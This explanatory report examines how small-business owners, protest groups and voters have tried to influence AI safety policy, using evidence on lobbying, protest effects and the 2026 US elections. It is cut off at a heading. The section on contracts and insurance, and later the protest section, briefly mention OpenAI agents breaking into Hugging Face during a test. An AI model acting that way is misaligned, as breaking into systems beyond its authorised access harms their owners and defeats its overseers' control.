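Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested whether campaign contributors change congressional staff's views. Staff may not admit this openly, so the researchers asked indirectly. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people and reported how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45% had gained a new perspective after speaking to a contributor. But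 with only about a hundred respondents, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors had better access to American municipal governments. Their experiment used freedom-of-information requests. Officials have a legal duty to answer these, so they had less room to favour donors than they do when choosing whom to meet.

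A record of political donations may, at most, help an owner meet someone more senior. Offering a legislator money in return for an official act is bribery. An owner who objects to the AI industry's political spending may prefer not to mention donations.

### Trade associations

An association can present one position on behalf of thousands of firms. In the survey that Henderson and colleagues used, at least a quarter of Republican staff called the US Chamber of Commerce very important when they considered legislation. A member can ask an association's board or staff to change a policy position, give different evidence to legislators or invite a speaker. A 40-person firm has little chance of changing a national association's position because the association has many other members to satisfy, some of them much larger. The same firm may be one of the larger members of a local chamber.

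Local chambers also pass on national messages. The Columbia Montour Chamber's *The Majority of Small Businesses Embrace Artificial Intelligence* repeats a US Chamber report that 77% of small firms using AI expect limits on the technology to hurt them. A chamber that passes on such material might also host a speaker who disagrees.

### Purchasing, contracts and insurance

A firm's purchases give it very little influence over AI developers. If 40 employees each use an AI subscription that costs $30 a month, the firm spends $14,400 a year. If the firm cancelled, a supplier with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose less than one-millionth of that revenue. Thousands of firms making the same demand could matter, but somebody would have to organise them.

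An owner has much more control over how the firm uses AI. A contract can require the supplier to report security incidents by a deadline, keep the firm's data out of training and give notice before changing the model. The owner can also require human approval before an AI agent pays a bill or deletes a file, and keep a record of errors to report to the supplier.

Business owners can check whether their liability insurance still covers claims over bad advice from their chatbots. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

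These precautions protect the firm and its customers but do little about existential risk. Contract terms apply to finished products, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test that no customer's contract covered. Insurers have more influence over AI developers they insure directly, but even then a premium can't account for a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim.

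### Staff and customers

Some employers ask their workers to contact legislators or support a candidate. In *Politics at Work*, Hertel-Fernandez found that about half of American managers reported some effort to mobilise their workers politically. In 2015, a quarter of employees said a boss had tried to mobilise them, and nearly four in ten said so around the 2016 election. One renewable energy company encouraged staff to write to Congress about a tax credit for wind power. Managers rated mobilisation as effective as a professional lobbyist and more effective than campaign contributions, although they were judging their own methods.

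Workers' answers in *American Employers as Political Machines* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2017) suggest that requests from employers increased political participation around the 2014 election about as much as requests from unions and parties did. Employers' requests were most effective when they warned of job losses.

The main ethical objection to employers recruiting workers into political advocacy is that a worker who writes to Congress for fear of losing a job is expressing the employer's opinion. Nearly three in ten employees worried about political retaliation at work, and 16% said it had happened to someone at their workplace. The Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics* describes a survey of more than 1,000 employees in which about 7% reported threats or messages that made them uncomfortable.

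Many private employers in the United States can legally discipline or even fire workers who refuse to take part in the company's political activity, according to Hertel-Fernandez (2016), *How Employers Recruit Their Workers into Politics*. Oregon, however, bans mandatory workplace meetings about politics. Owners can't assume that their staff agree with one another. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* reports that more than 60% of workers have colleagues with different political affiliations.

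An owner could offer staff an optional talk on AI with a speaker from each side of the debate, and never ask who later contacted a legislator. But in a firm of 40 people, the owner will notice who doesn't attend, so even an optional talk puts some pressure on staff to go.

Customers can ignore an owner's message or take their business elsewhere. In 2015, Starbucks asked baristas to write "Race Together" on cups to start conversations about race, but ended the practice after about a week of public ridicule. An owner who puts a leaflet about AI on the counter may reach people whom campaigners don't, but there is no good evidence that the leaflet would persuade them.

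### Why owners leave the work to others

Even owners with good access have a reason to do nothing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups rarely organise to pursue a shared interest, even when every member would gain. Members benefit from a success whether or not they contributed, and a single contribution hardly affects the outcome. The resulting incentive to leave a shared cause to others is called the free-rider problem.

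Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 small firms would each gain $50,000 if a campaign for AI safety standards succeeded, perhaps because they would suffer less AI-assisted fraud. Suppose also that each $2,000 contribution raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000.

- One firm's contribution brings that firm an expected gain of 0.00001 × $50,000, or 50 cents.
- The same contribution brings all 10,000 firms together an expected gain of $5,000.
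- If every firm contributes, the chance of success rises by 10 percentage points, and each firm gets an expected $5,000 for its $2,000.

An owner who considers only the firm's finances won't pay $2,000 to get 50 cents back. If every owner reasons this way, the campaign never starts, even though the firms would have been $3,000 better off on average if they had contributed together.

The problem remains even when the danger is extinction. Suppose the campaign's success would reduce the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, and the owner values each of four lives in the family at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The contribution is then worth 0.00001 × 0.1 × $40 million, or $40, to the family. It is worth making only if the owner also cares about people outside the family. If the owner values 1,000 lives at $10 million each, the contribution is worth $10,000.

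Existing associations partly avoid the free-rider problem because firms already pay dues for other reasons. A chamber of commerce attracts members with services such as training or discounted insurance, then spends part of their dues on politics. Olson called this kind of lobbying a "by-product" and called benefits that only contributors receive "selective incentives." An owners' group on AI could offer members tested contract clauses, advice on insurance exclusions and alerts about AI incidents, and spend part of their dues on advocacy.

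Other groups have relied on personal conviction, or on members' wish to be known for supporting a cause.

### Business groups that campaigned for public causes

Business Executives Move for Vietnam Peace relied largely on its members' conviction. Henry Niles, chairman of the Baltimore Life Insurance Company, and other executives founded it in 1967. They lobbied Congress, advertised against the war and argued that it was harming the economy. The group went to court after a Washington radio station refused to sell it airtime. It lost at the Supreme Court in May 1973, four months after the United States signed a peace agreement.

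The group made it easier for other executives to oppose the war without looking like radicals. But it can't take credit for ending the war, because American casualties, mass protests and falling public support were also putting pressure on the government. The group also gave its members campaigning experience. Harold Willens, one of its leaders, later led California's 1982 ballot campaign for a nuclear freeze.

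Ben Cohen, co-founder of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, started Business Leaders for Sensible Priorities in the 1990s. Its members wanted to move about 15% of the Pentagon's budget to schools, health care and other domestic programmes. Cohen explained the budget with stacks of Oreo cookies, which attracted attention and were easy to understand. The group failed to achieve its main demand. American military spending more than doubled in cash terms between 2000 and 2010, mainly because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which a few hundred executives could hardly have prevented.

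Ceres, a coalition of investors and environmental groups, has the most concrete record of the three. It began in 1989, the year of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and asked companies to adopt a code of environmental conduct. In 1997 it helped start the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards thousands of companies now use to report on their environmental and social effects. It also joined investors in petitioning the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2010 issued guidance on how companies should disclose climate risks. Companies that signed up improved their reputations, a benefit that free riders didn't share.

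Ceres had less success with limits on emissions than with disclosure. It organised companies such as Nike and Starbucks to support a national climate law, but the main bill failed in the Senate in 2010. Ceres had paid advocacy staff and investors who could vote at shareholder meetings, and the owner of a 40-person private firm has neither. Owners campaigning for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence would also be asking for something much stricter than disclosure.

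### Where small businesses stood in 2026

No small-business association appears to have campaigned on existential risk from AI by late 2026. The businesspeople who signed the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, from Richard Branson to the owners of small firms, did so as individuals. They have no organisation of their own to recruit others or arrange meetings.

The US Chamber of Commerce has campaigned mainly against conflicting state laws. Its 2025 survey covered 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees (IPWatchdog, *U.S. Chamber Report*, 2025). Of these, 58% used generative AI, up from 40% (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber's Latest Empowering Small Business Report Shows Majority of Businesses*, 2025), and 65% worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024 (CIO Dive). The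 Chamber made the same argument to legislators at a hearing on 30 June (TechInformed, *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*).

These answers show little about what small firms think of rules for frontier developers, because the question combined several kinds of law. Worry about fifty different state laws is also a reason to want one national standard. The Chamber's concern conflicts with the position of the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

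Owners who use AI are more likely to report positive effects than negative ones. *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026) reports that 54% of employers using AI saw a mostly positive effect on how long tasks took, and 47% on the quality of work. Only 3 to 4% saw a mostly negative effect on any of the three measures described. The poll asked about AI at work, so an owner who reported these benefits could still fear superintelligence.

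The same Ipsos poll, the *Small Business Index* (2026), suggests that few owners think of AI as a pressing business problem. 57% named inflation as one of their two biggest challenges. AI wasn't one of the listed answers, but only 3% chose "something else". Sullivan's outlook (2023), which the Chamber updated in November 2026, still describes owners as anxious about inflation and looking for measurable gains from AI.

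Other associations give AI less prominence. In June 2026, the National Federation of Independent Business was running advertisements in Texas against a rule on reporting company ownership (NFIB, 2026). The campaign shows one of its priorities but not its view of AI. Britain's Federation of Small Businesses has treated AI mainly as a question of adoption and skills.

Small Business Majority, an American advocacy group, may be more open to regulation. *Voice of Main Street Small Businesses Strained by Rising Costs* (2026), a survey of the group's own network, found that owners supported anti-monopoly rules. These owners may be more sympathetic to regulation than others, but the result shows that some small firms welcome rules aimed at large companies.

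### The case against an owner joining the campaign

Regulation often costs small firms more per employee than large ones. If a rule costs every business $20,000, a 40-person firm pays $500 per employee and a 10,000-person firm pays $2. In the Ipsos poll, 37% of owners said they were spending more time or resources on government requirements than six months earlier, and 6% said they were spending less.

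Rules for frontier developers wouldn't require a bakery or an accountancy firm to test models, although developers could pass their costs on through higher prices. The danger for small firms is broad rules that cover anyone who uses AI, so an owner could ask legislators for duties that apply only above a high threshold of computing power.

Strict rules may also protect the largest AI companies from competition. OpenAI or Google can afford lawyers and safety auditors more easily than a start-up can, and small businesses could pay more for AI if there are fewer suppliers. Applying the rules only above a computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not a new company trying to build a frontier model. Someone who believes such models could cause extinction may accept less competition in exchange for safety, but anyone who doubts this has good reason to object.

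Small firms also increasingly depend on AI tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026) reports that half of small-business workers use AI at work. A conditional prohibition on superintelligence could leave today's tools available, but a pause on more powerful models might delay improvements that firms are counting on. An owner who supports a pause should acknowledge this drawback, because customers and other owners will raise it.

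### A 40-person firm with ten hours a month

The table shows one way an American owner with 40 employees could divide 120 hours a year and a budget of $5,000. The costs are estimates, and the last two options get no time or money.

| Option | Yearly cost | Audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet own legislators or their staff | 20 hours | Three congressional offices | Staff say in-person meetings matter, but no experiment has tested small firms |
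| Recruit 19 other owners | 50 hours, $500 | The owners and their legislators | An experiment with imagined letters |
| Arrange a talk at the local chamber | 20 hours | Local owners, perhaps district staff | Interviews with congressional staff |
| Improve AI contracts and records | 15 hours, $1,000 | The firm's suppliers | Useful to the firm, with no known effect on frontier AI |
| Donate to a campaign | 5 hours, $3,500 | Depends on the campaign | ControlAI's British results, without a comparison group |
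| Volunteer a skill | 10 hours | A campaign group | Little direct evidence |
| Mobilise staff | A few hours | 40 employees | Surveys suggest it works, partly through fear |
| Write to customers | A few hours | The firm's customers | No direct test |

Recruiting other owners gets the most time because a small group can make a large difference. In the letter experiment that Henderson and colleagues report, staff predicted how likely they would be to mention imaginary letters to their boss. The rating was 2.08 out of 4 for two letters, 3.00 for 20 and 3.44 for 200, so going from 2 letters to 20 made more difference than going from 20 to 200. Twenty owners is a realistic target for someone with good local contacts. Staff also said they would be less likely to mention similarly worded letters, which is a reason for each owner to describe their own business in their own words.

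The group should ask for one specific act, such as cosponsoring a bill that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. An owner who wants a conditional prohibition should say so and explain why the smaller measure would help.

Based on a rough estimate from ControlAI's British campaign, the $3,500 donation pays for slightly less than one legislator's signature. The campaign used about eight working days of staff time for each signature, or about $4,000 if a working day costs $500 including overheads. An extra donation may achieve more or less than this average. ControlAI also won about one signature for every two meetings, but an owner with no campaigning experience shouldn't expect to do as well in three meetings of their own.

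MIRI's *Take Action* lists groups that accept donations, including the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety. MIRI also seeks funding for itself, and parts of the page date from 2024, so a donor should check what each group does now and how it would use more money. Gifts to American charities are usually tax-deductible, but charities may do only limited lobbying. Advocacy organisations can lobby more freely, but gifts to them generally aren't deductible.

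MIRI advises volunteers to be candid, build broad coalitions and favour communication that reaches many people. An owner who isn't a confident speaker may help a small group more by doing its accounts, printing its leaflets or lending it a meeting room.

After a year, the owner can check how many other owners joined, how many meetings took place, and whether any legislator did what the group asked. If owners joined but no legislator acted, the group could try state legislators, who receive far less lobbying than Congress. If hardly any owners joined, the 50 hours of recruiting would probably be better spent helping an existing campaign.

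## Protest and local organising

Protesters try to show legislators how many voters care about AI risk, since a private briefing can explain the risk but can't show the level of public concern. The largest AI safety marches in 2026 drew a few hundred people each, while residents of a single small town have gathered more signatures than that against one data centre.

### The groups and what they ask for

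PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, is the largest international group campaigning on the risk of extinction from AI. Its British branch wants a global pause regulated by an international agency, and thinks governments could enforce one because so few companies make advanced AI chips. The branch costs about £100,000 a year to run. Its protests sometimes lead to lobbying. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a weekend event after which several participants met their members of the European Parliament and discussed, among other things, whether European rules should cover AI systems that companies use only internally.

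The group Stop AI wants to end the development of advanced AI, and its members have broken the law by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, leads Stop the AI Race. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. Such a promise removes the fear of slowing down alone in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined the march because of this narrow demand and would not have joined one against AI in general.

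The promise is also easy to make, because it binds nobody until every rival acts. On the event page for its July march, Stop The AI Race noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would be open to a conditional pause. His statement, made in an interview, is still far from a commitment that others can check.

The group has since turned to governments. In September it called for a global treaty and asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November it asked Presidents Trump and Xi for a treaty banning superintelligence. This change makes sense because a promise that depends on rivals' behaviour needs someone to verify that behaviour, which a city council can't do.

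Other groups campaign against harms that are already happening. Pull The Plug, which helped organise the London march in February, focuses on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, and scheduled its own march for 5 December. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions in the United States launched a non-profit called Irreplaceable in August. Irreplaceable organised a walkout on 20 October across 50 cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Humans in Control, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race among the partners, but does not list Torchbearer Community, the group that some ControlAI staff founded.

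Some local organising involves no protest. *Get Involved*, a guide for volunteers, describes seven kinds of outreach, from a single conversation to a half-day stall at a public event. It tells volunteers not to debate, endorse candidates or improvise statistics. These rules should keep them on good terms with their neighbours, but volunteers who only inform people put no pressure on legislators.

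### How many people marched

Reports of the same event often disagree about its size.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Lowest report | Highest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | About 300 | "Thousands" |
| 21 March | San Francisco | "Dozens" | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Over 200 | About 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | "Dozens" |
| 20 October | San Francisco, in a national walkout | About two dozen | – |
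| 14 November | San Francisco, with rallies in about 20 cities | About 150 | – |
| 21–22 November | London | "Hundreds" | About 1,000 |

The July march was the largest AI safety protest in the United States up to that point, with probably between 200 and 400 people. Financial Express gives the highest figure, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, gives the lowest. *San Francisco*, from the left-wing German site rf-news, reports about 350.

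London's November march may have been larger than the one in February. Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ* repeats a count of about 1,000 from the Russian state news agency TASS, but Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* and Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* mention only hundreds. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put the February turnout in the "thousands", but PauseAI (2026), which helped to organise that march and had no reason to undercount it, claimed just over 300.

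Trazzi gave the higher figure for the March protest in San Francisco, and Campbell (2026) gave the lower one in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. The lower September figure comes from Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* gives the November figure for San Francisco and reports that about 100 people marched in Paris.

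Attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has roughly doubled every seven months since the group began. The February 2026 protest drew 300 people, and at that rate a march would draw 10,000 about three years later. But few movements grow so steadily. In San Francisco, fewer people marched in September and November than in July, even though OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in between the July and September marches. The September march was on a Thursday, which explains part of the drop, but the November march was on a Saturday.

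### What research says about the effects of protest

Marching takes more effort than answering a poll, so politicians can learn from a crowd how strongly people feel. In a 2017 study, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this by showing Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited to vary what the protesters were like. Large crowds and agreement among the protesters had the largest effects on the politicians' views.

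AI protests have been weak at presenting a unified message and at making it easy to understand. The July marchers in San Francisco complained about rents, job cuts, extinction and environmental harm. Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that some signs outside Anthropic's offices in November read "Ban RSI", an abbreviation of recursive self-improvement that few passers-by would recognise. A speaker at the February march in London, quoted in Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, argued instead that when people with such different concerns all want AI to slow down, others should listen. That argument could persuade a politician who hears the shared demand clearly, but it is less likely to persuade one who sees twenty different placards.

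Protests can also recruit people who go on to do other political work. The best evidence comes from Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), who studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009. Large rallies happen where a movement is already popular, so the study compared counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day, some of which stayed dry. More people attended in the dry counties, where the movement was later stronger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 additional Republican votes, far more than the protesters could have cast themselves.

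Rain falls on whole regions at once, so the study contains fewer independent comparisons than its number of counties suggests. Jonathan Mellon has also listed 194 other ways in which weather might distort studies of this kind. Still, one wet afternoon seems unlikely to have changed votes 18 months later except through its effect on the rallies. It is less clear whether the result applies to AI, because hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies and the Republican Party was ready to nominate candidates who agreed with them. Even at 14 votes per protester, a march of 400 would produce only 5,600 votes, and AI protesters have no comparable party to support.

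Protests can reach people who never saw them through news coverage. Omar Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, led newspapers and members of Congress to talk about civil rights. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5% higher. When protesters started the violence, coverage shifted towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's assassination, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's election.

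The second estimate separates cause from effect better, but its range is wide. The case for peaceful protest also depends partly on repression, which made the injustice visible on television. AI marchers have faced nothing similar. In July, San Francisco police closed streets so the march could pass.

A radical group may help a moderate one by making it look reasonable, an outcome researchers call a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Reading about a group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not increase their support.

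Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar change outside the laboratory after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, although the study had no comparison group. Both studies measured support for an organisation, which is easier to win than support for a law. In the experiments, researchers also told participants clearly that there were two groups. Outside an experiment, people can confuse PauseAI with Stop AI, and may then blame the more moderate PauseAI for Stop AI's tactics.

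Activists sometimes claim that a movement can't fail once 3.5% of the population joins it, a figure Erica Chenoweth derived from twentieth-century campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. In 2020, Chenoweth named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain after 2011, and noted that most successful campaigns had never reached 3.5%. Kyle Matthews criticised Extinction Rebellion that year for applying the figure to climate policy in democracies. The same objection applies to AI, because regulating an industry requires a majority of legislators, not the fall of a government. About a million people, 1.7% of the population, marched in London against the Iraq war in 2003 without preventing it, while the Big Ask got its climate law after about 0.3% of the population wrote to their MPs.

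### Why data centres fill meeting rooms

Many more people in the United States have organised against data centres than against superintelligence. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were opposing data centre projects, over twice as many as at the start of the year. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that ended a proposed project. Some councils have moved public meetings outdoors because the rooms were too small.

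A data centre is easier to organise against than superintelligence. It has a known site, a date on which local officials vote, and neighbours who expect noise, higher electricity bills or pressure on the water supply. The officials live nearby and can reject the project, and a resident can attend one meeting and see the result that evening. Someone worried about superintelligence has no such vote to attend, and no local official controls the companies doing the work. This contrast fits the British trial described earlier, in which environmental harms did most to make people willing to act.

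Opposition to local data centres is also common among people who don't attend meetings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 49% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed it, while 21% supported it and 30% were neutral. Gallup found that seven in ten were opposed. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, 70% were opposed, so the two polls differ less than they first appear to.

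These residents have won several decisions. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project, and St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Opponents won a pause on approvals in Texas. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Those totals include both cancelled and delayed projects, some of which might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers.

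### Whether that opposition helps AI safety

The strongest reason for AI safety campaigners to welcome local opposition to data centres is that it draws public attention to AI. A voter who ranks AI below grocery prices may care a great deal about a data centre that raises the electricity bill. Local campaigns also teach people to get others to meetings, read planning applications and question officials. Some of the organisations involved have already taken up the broader issue of AI. Food & Water Watch, which works on water and energy, joined the October walkout and asks Congress to ban superintelligence. If refusals slow data centre construction enough, they could also slow frontier AI, since training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power.

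But a refusal in one place often moves construction to another. After Tucson's vote, the developer pursued the same site under county rules, using air cooling instead of city water. Microsoft dropped a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 and looked for another site in the region. If projects moved abroad, they might be harder to reach for inspectors checking compliance with a future treaty.

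A developer can also settle residents' main complaints without making AI any safer, by paying for new power lines and recycling its water. These measures don't restrict which models it can train. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a local ban lost its majority when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. Many opponents would therefore probably accept a better-run data centre.

So far there is more evidence that organisations have joined forces than that their supporters have. At the San Francisco rally in October, signs about water appeared beside calls to freeze AI, but only about two dozen people came. Campaigners could test whether local opponents care about frontier AI by counting how many sign a petition on it at a planning meeting. Until someone tries this, the local opposition is better seen as a source of possible recruits than as a force slowing the development of superintelligence.

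### Arrests, disruption and violence

Disruptive protest attracts attention but usually reduces sympathy for the protesters. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme actions, such as blocking a road, made people identify less with protesters and support their movement less. This is consistent with the radical flank studies, since a disruptive group can lose support while a moderate one gains it.

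Activists have accepted arrest as part of this kind of protest. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Stop AI went further and used its members' prosecution to involve OpenAI in the case. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman received a subpoena to testify, and also describes the jailing of Stop AI's co-founder, Guido Reichstadter. Trials can bring more coverage than the original protest, but they also take up activists' time and money.

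Violence by individuals is a much more serious danger. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder, had threatened the company's employees. Kirchner had disappeared, and Stop AI warned the large AI companies and the public. The group has since removed its founders. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US pointed out that it was a separate organisation and that its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law.

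On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, with attempted murder and arson, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had written online about AI causing human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that in December he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord forum that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator had warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

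PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's connection to the group. He had joined its forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other role. PauseAI banned him after the attack. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Both responses were quick and clear, but commentators had already called the suspect a PauseAI activist.

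A writer at Techdirt argues that warnings of extinction can radicalise people, because someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. Campaigners can't dismiss this by saying they never called for violence, since the argument is about what listeners might infer. Their best reply is that violence would not reduce the danger. In *You can't trust violence*, a campaigner argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. Wasow's results support the first prediction.

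PauseAI also argues that people with peaceful ways to act are less likely to turn to violence on their own. One or two cases are too few to test either this claim or the critics', and Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence as of April. Whichever side is right, a group that discusses extinction in an open forum can take precautions, such as having moderators follow up on ambiguous messages and setting a rule for when to call the police.

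## AI in the 2026 United States elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and 35 senators, and Democrats won control of both chambers. Two donor networks with opposing views on AI regulation each spent more than $50 million on the campaign. Several candidates who opposed data centres won important races, but there is little evidence that fear of losing control of AI decided any of them.

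### When an issue costs a candidate votes

A candidate can lose an election over an issue only if the candidates differ on it, voters know that they differ, and enough voters change their vote because of it.

Let *w* be the share of voters who care strongly about the issue, *k* the fraction of those voters who know how the candidates differ on it, and *s* the fraction of that second group who switch candidates as a result. If they all switch in the same direction, the gap between two candidates changes by 2*wks*, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Suppose 10% of voters care strongly, half of them know the difference, and a fifth of those switch. Then 1% of all voters switch and the gap changes by 2 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race but not a safe seat.

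Voters probably switch candidates more easily in a primary, because the candidates belong to the same party. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had no average effect on whom people chose in general elections, but they did find effects in primaries.

### Where the candidates differed

Many candidates differed openly on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions against them. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on construction. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor she defeated, had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced during the election year that the state would stop issuing permits. Nazzaro and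 Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only". Abbott's reversal suggests that he expected his earlier position to lose him votes.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful Senate campaign against Jon Husted. The Republican Senate campaign committee had called the issue an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck."

Races in which the candidates disagreed about existential risk are harder to find. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, after people had voted. Voters could also learn little about where candidates stood from some of the industry's advertising. An early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and praised investment in American technology without mentioning AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first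 candidate ads*).

### What the exit polls measured

The exit polls published by NBC and CBS come from the same survey, so one can't be used to confirm the other. The polling company SSRS conducted it for a group of outlets including the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*.

In NBC's results, 56% of voters said data centres were a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, and 76% would oppose a company building one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters", but not the most crucial issue.

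The 56% total is less impressive when compared with the ratings for other factors. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and CBS News (2026) found about the same for government corruption. Voters rated each factor separately, so they could call all of them crucial.

The survey also asked voters to pick the country's most important issue from six options. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy, 33% the state of democracy, 14% immigration and 8% health care, with foreign policy and crime further behind. AI was not an option, so the survey didn't measure how many people would have picked it. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) included AI in a longer list, and 1% ranked it first and 3% second, while 46% ranked the cost of living first or second.

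Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but CBS News found that they still voted mostly for Republican candidates, so *s* was close to zero for most of these voters.

Published descriptions of the 56% figure also differ. CBS refers to "AI data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* refers to "AI and data centers". CBS summarises the question without quoting it, so the safest interpretation is that voters were judging only data centres.

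A question about "AI and data centers" could not measure concern about loss of control, because someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about extinction could both answer "crucial". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represented fears about jobs, energy prices and corrupt technology oligarchs. He did not mention loss of control, although as an AI safety campaigner he had reason to.

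Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll also said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS found that voters who held this view tended to oppose local data centres. This suggests that the opposition is about more than noise and water, but voters may think AI is harmful because of job losses or chatbots rather than loss of control. A pollster would have to ask separately about loss of control and whether concern about it had changed anyone's vote.

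### The two funding networks

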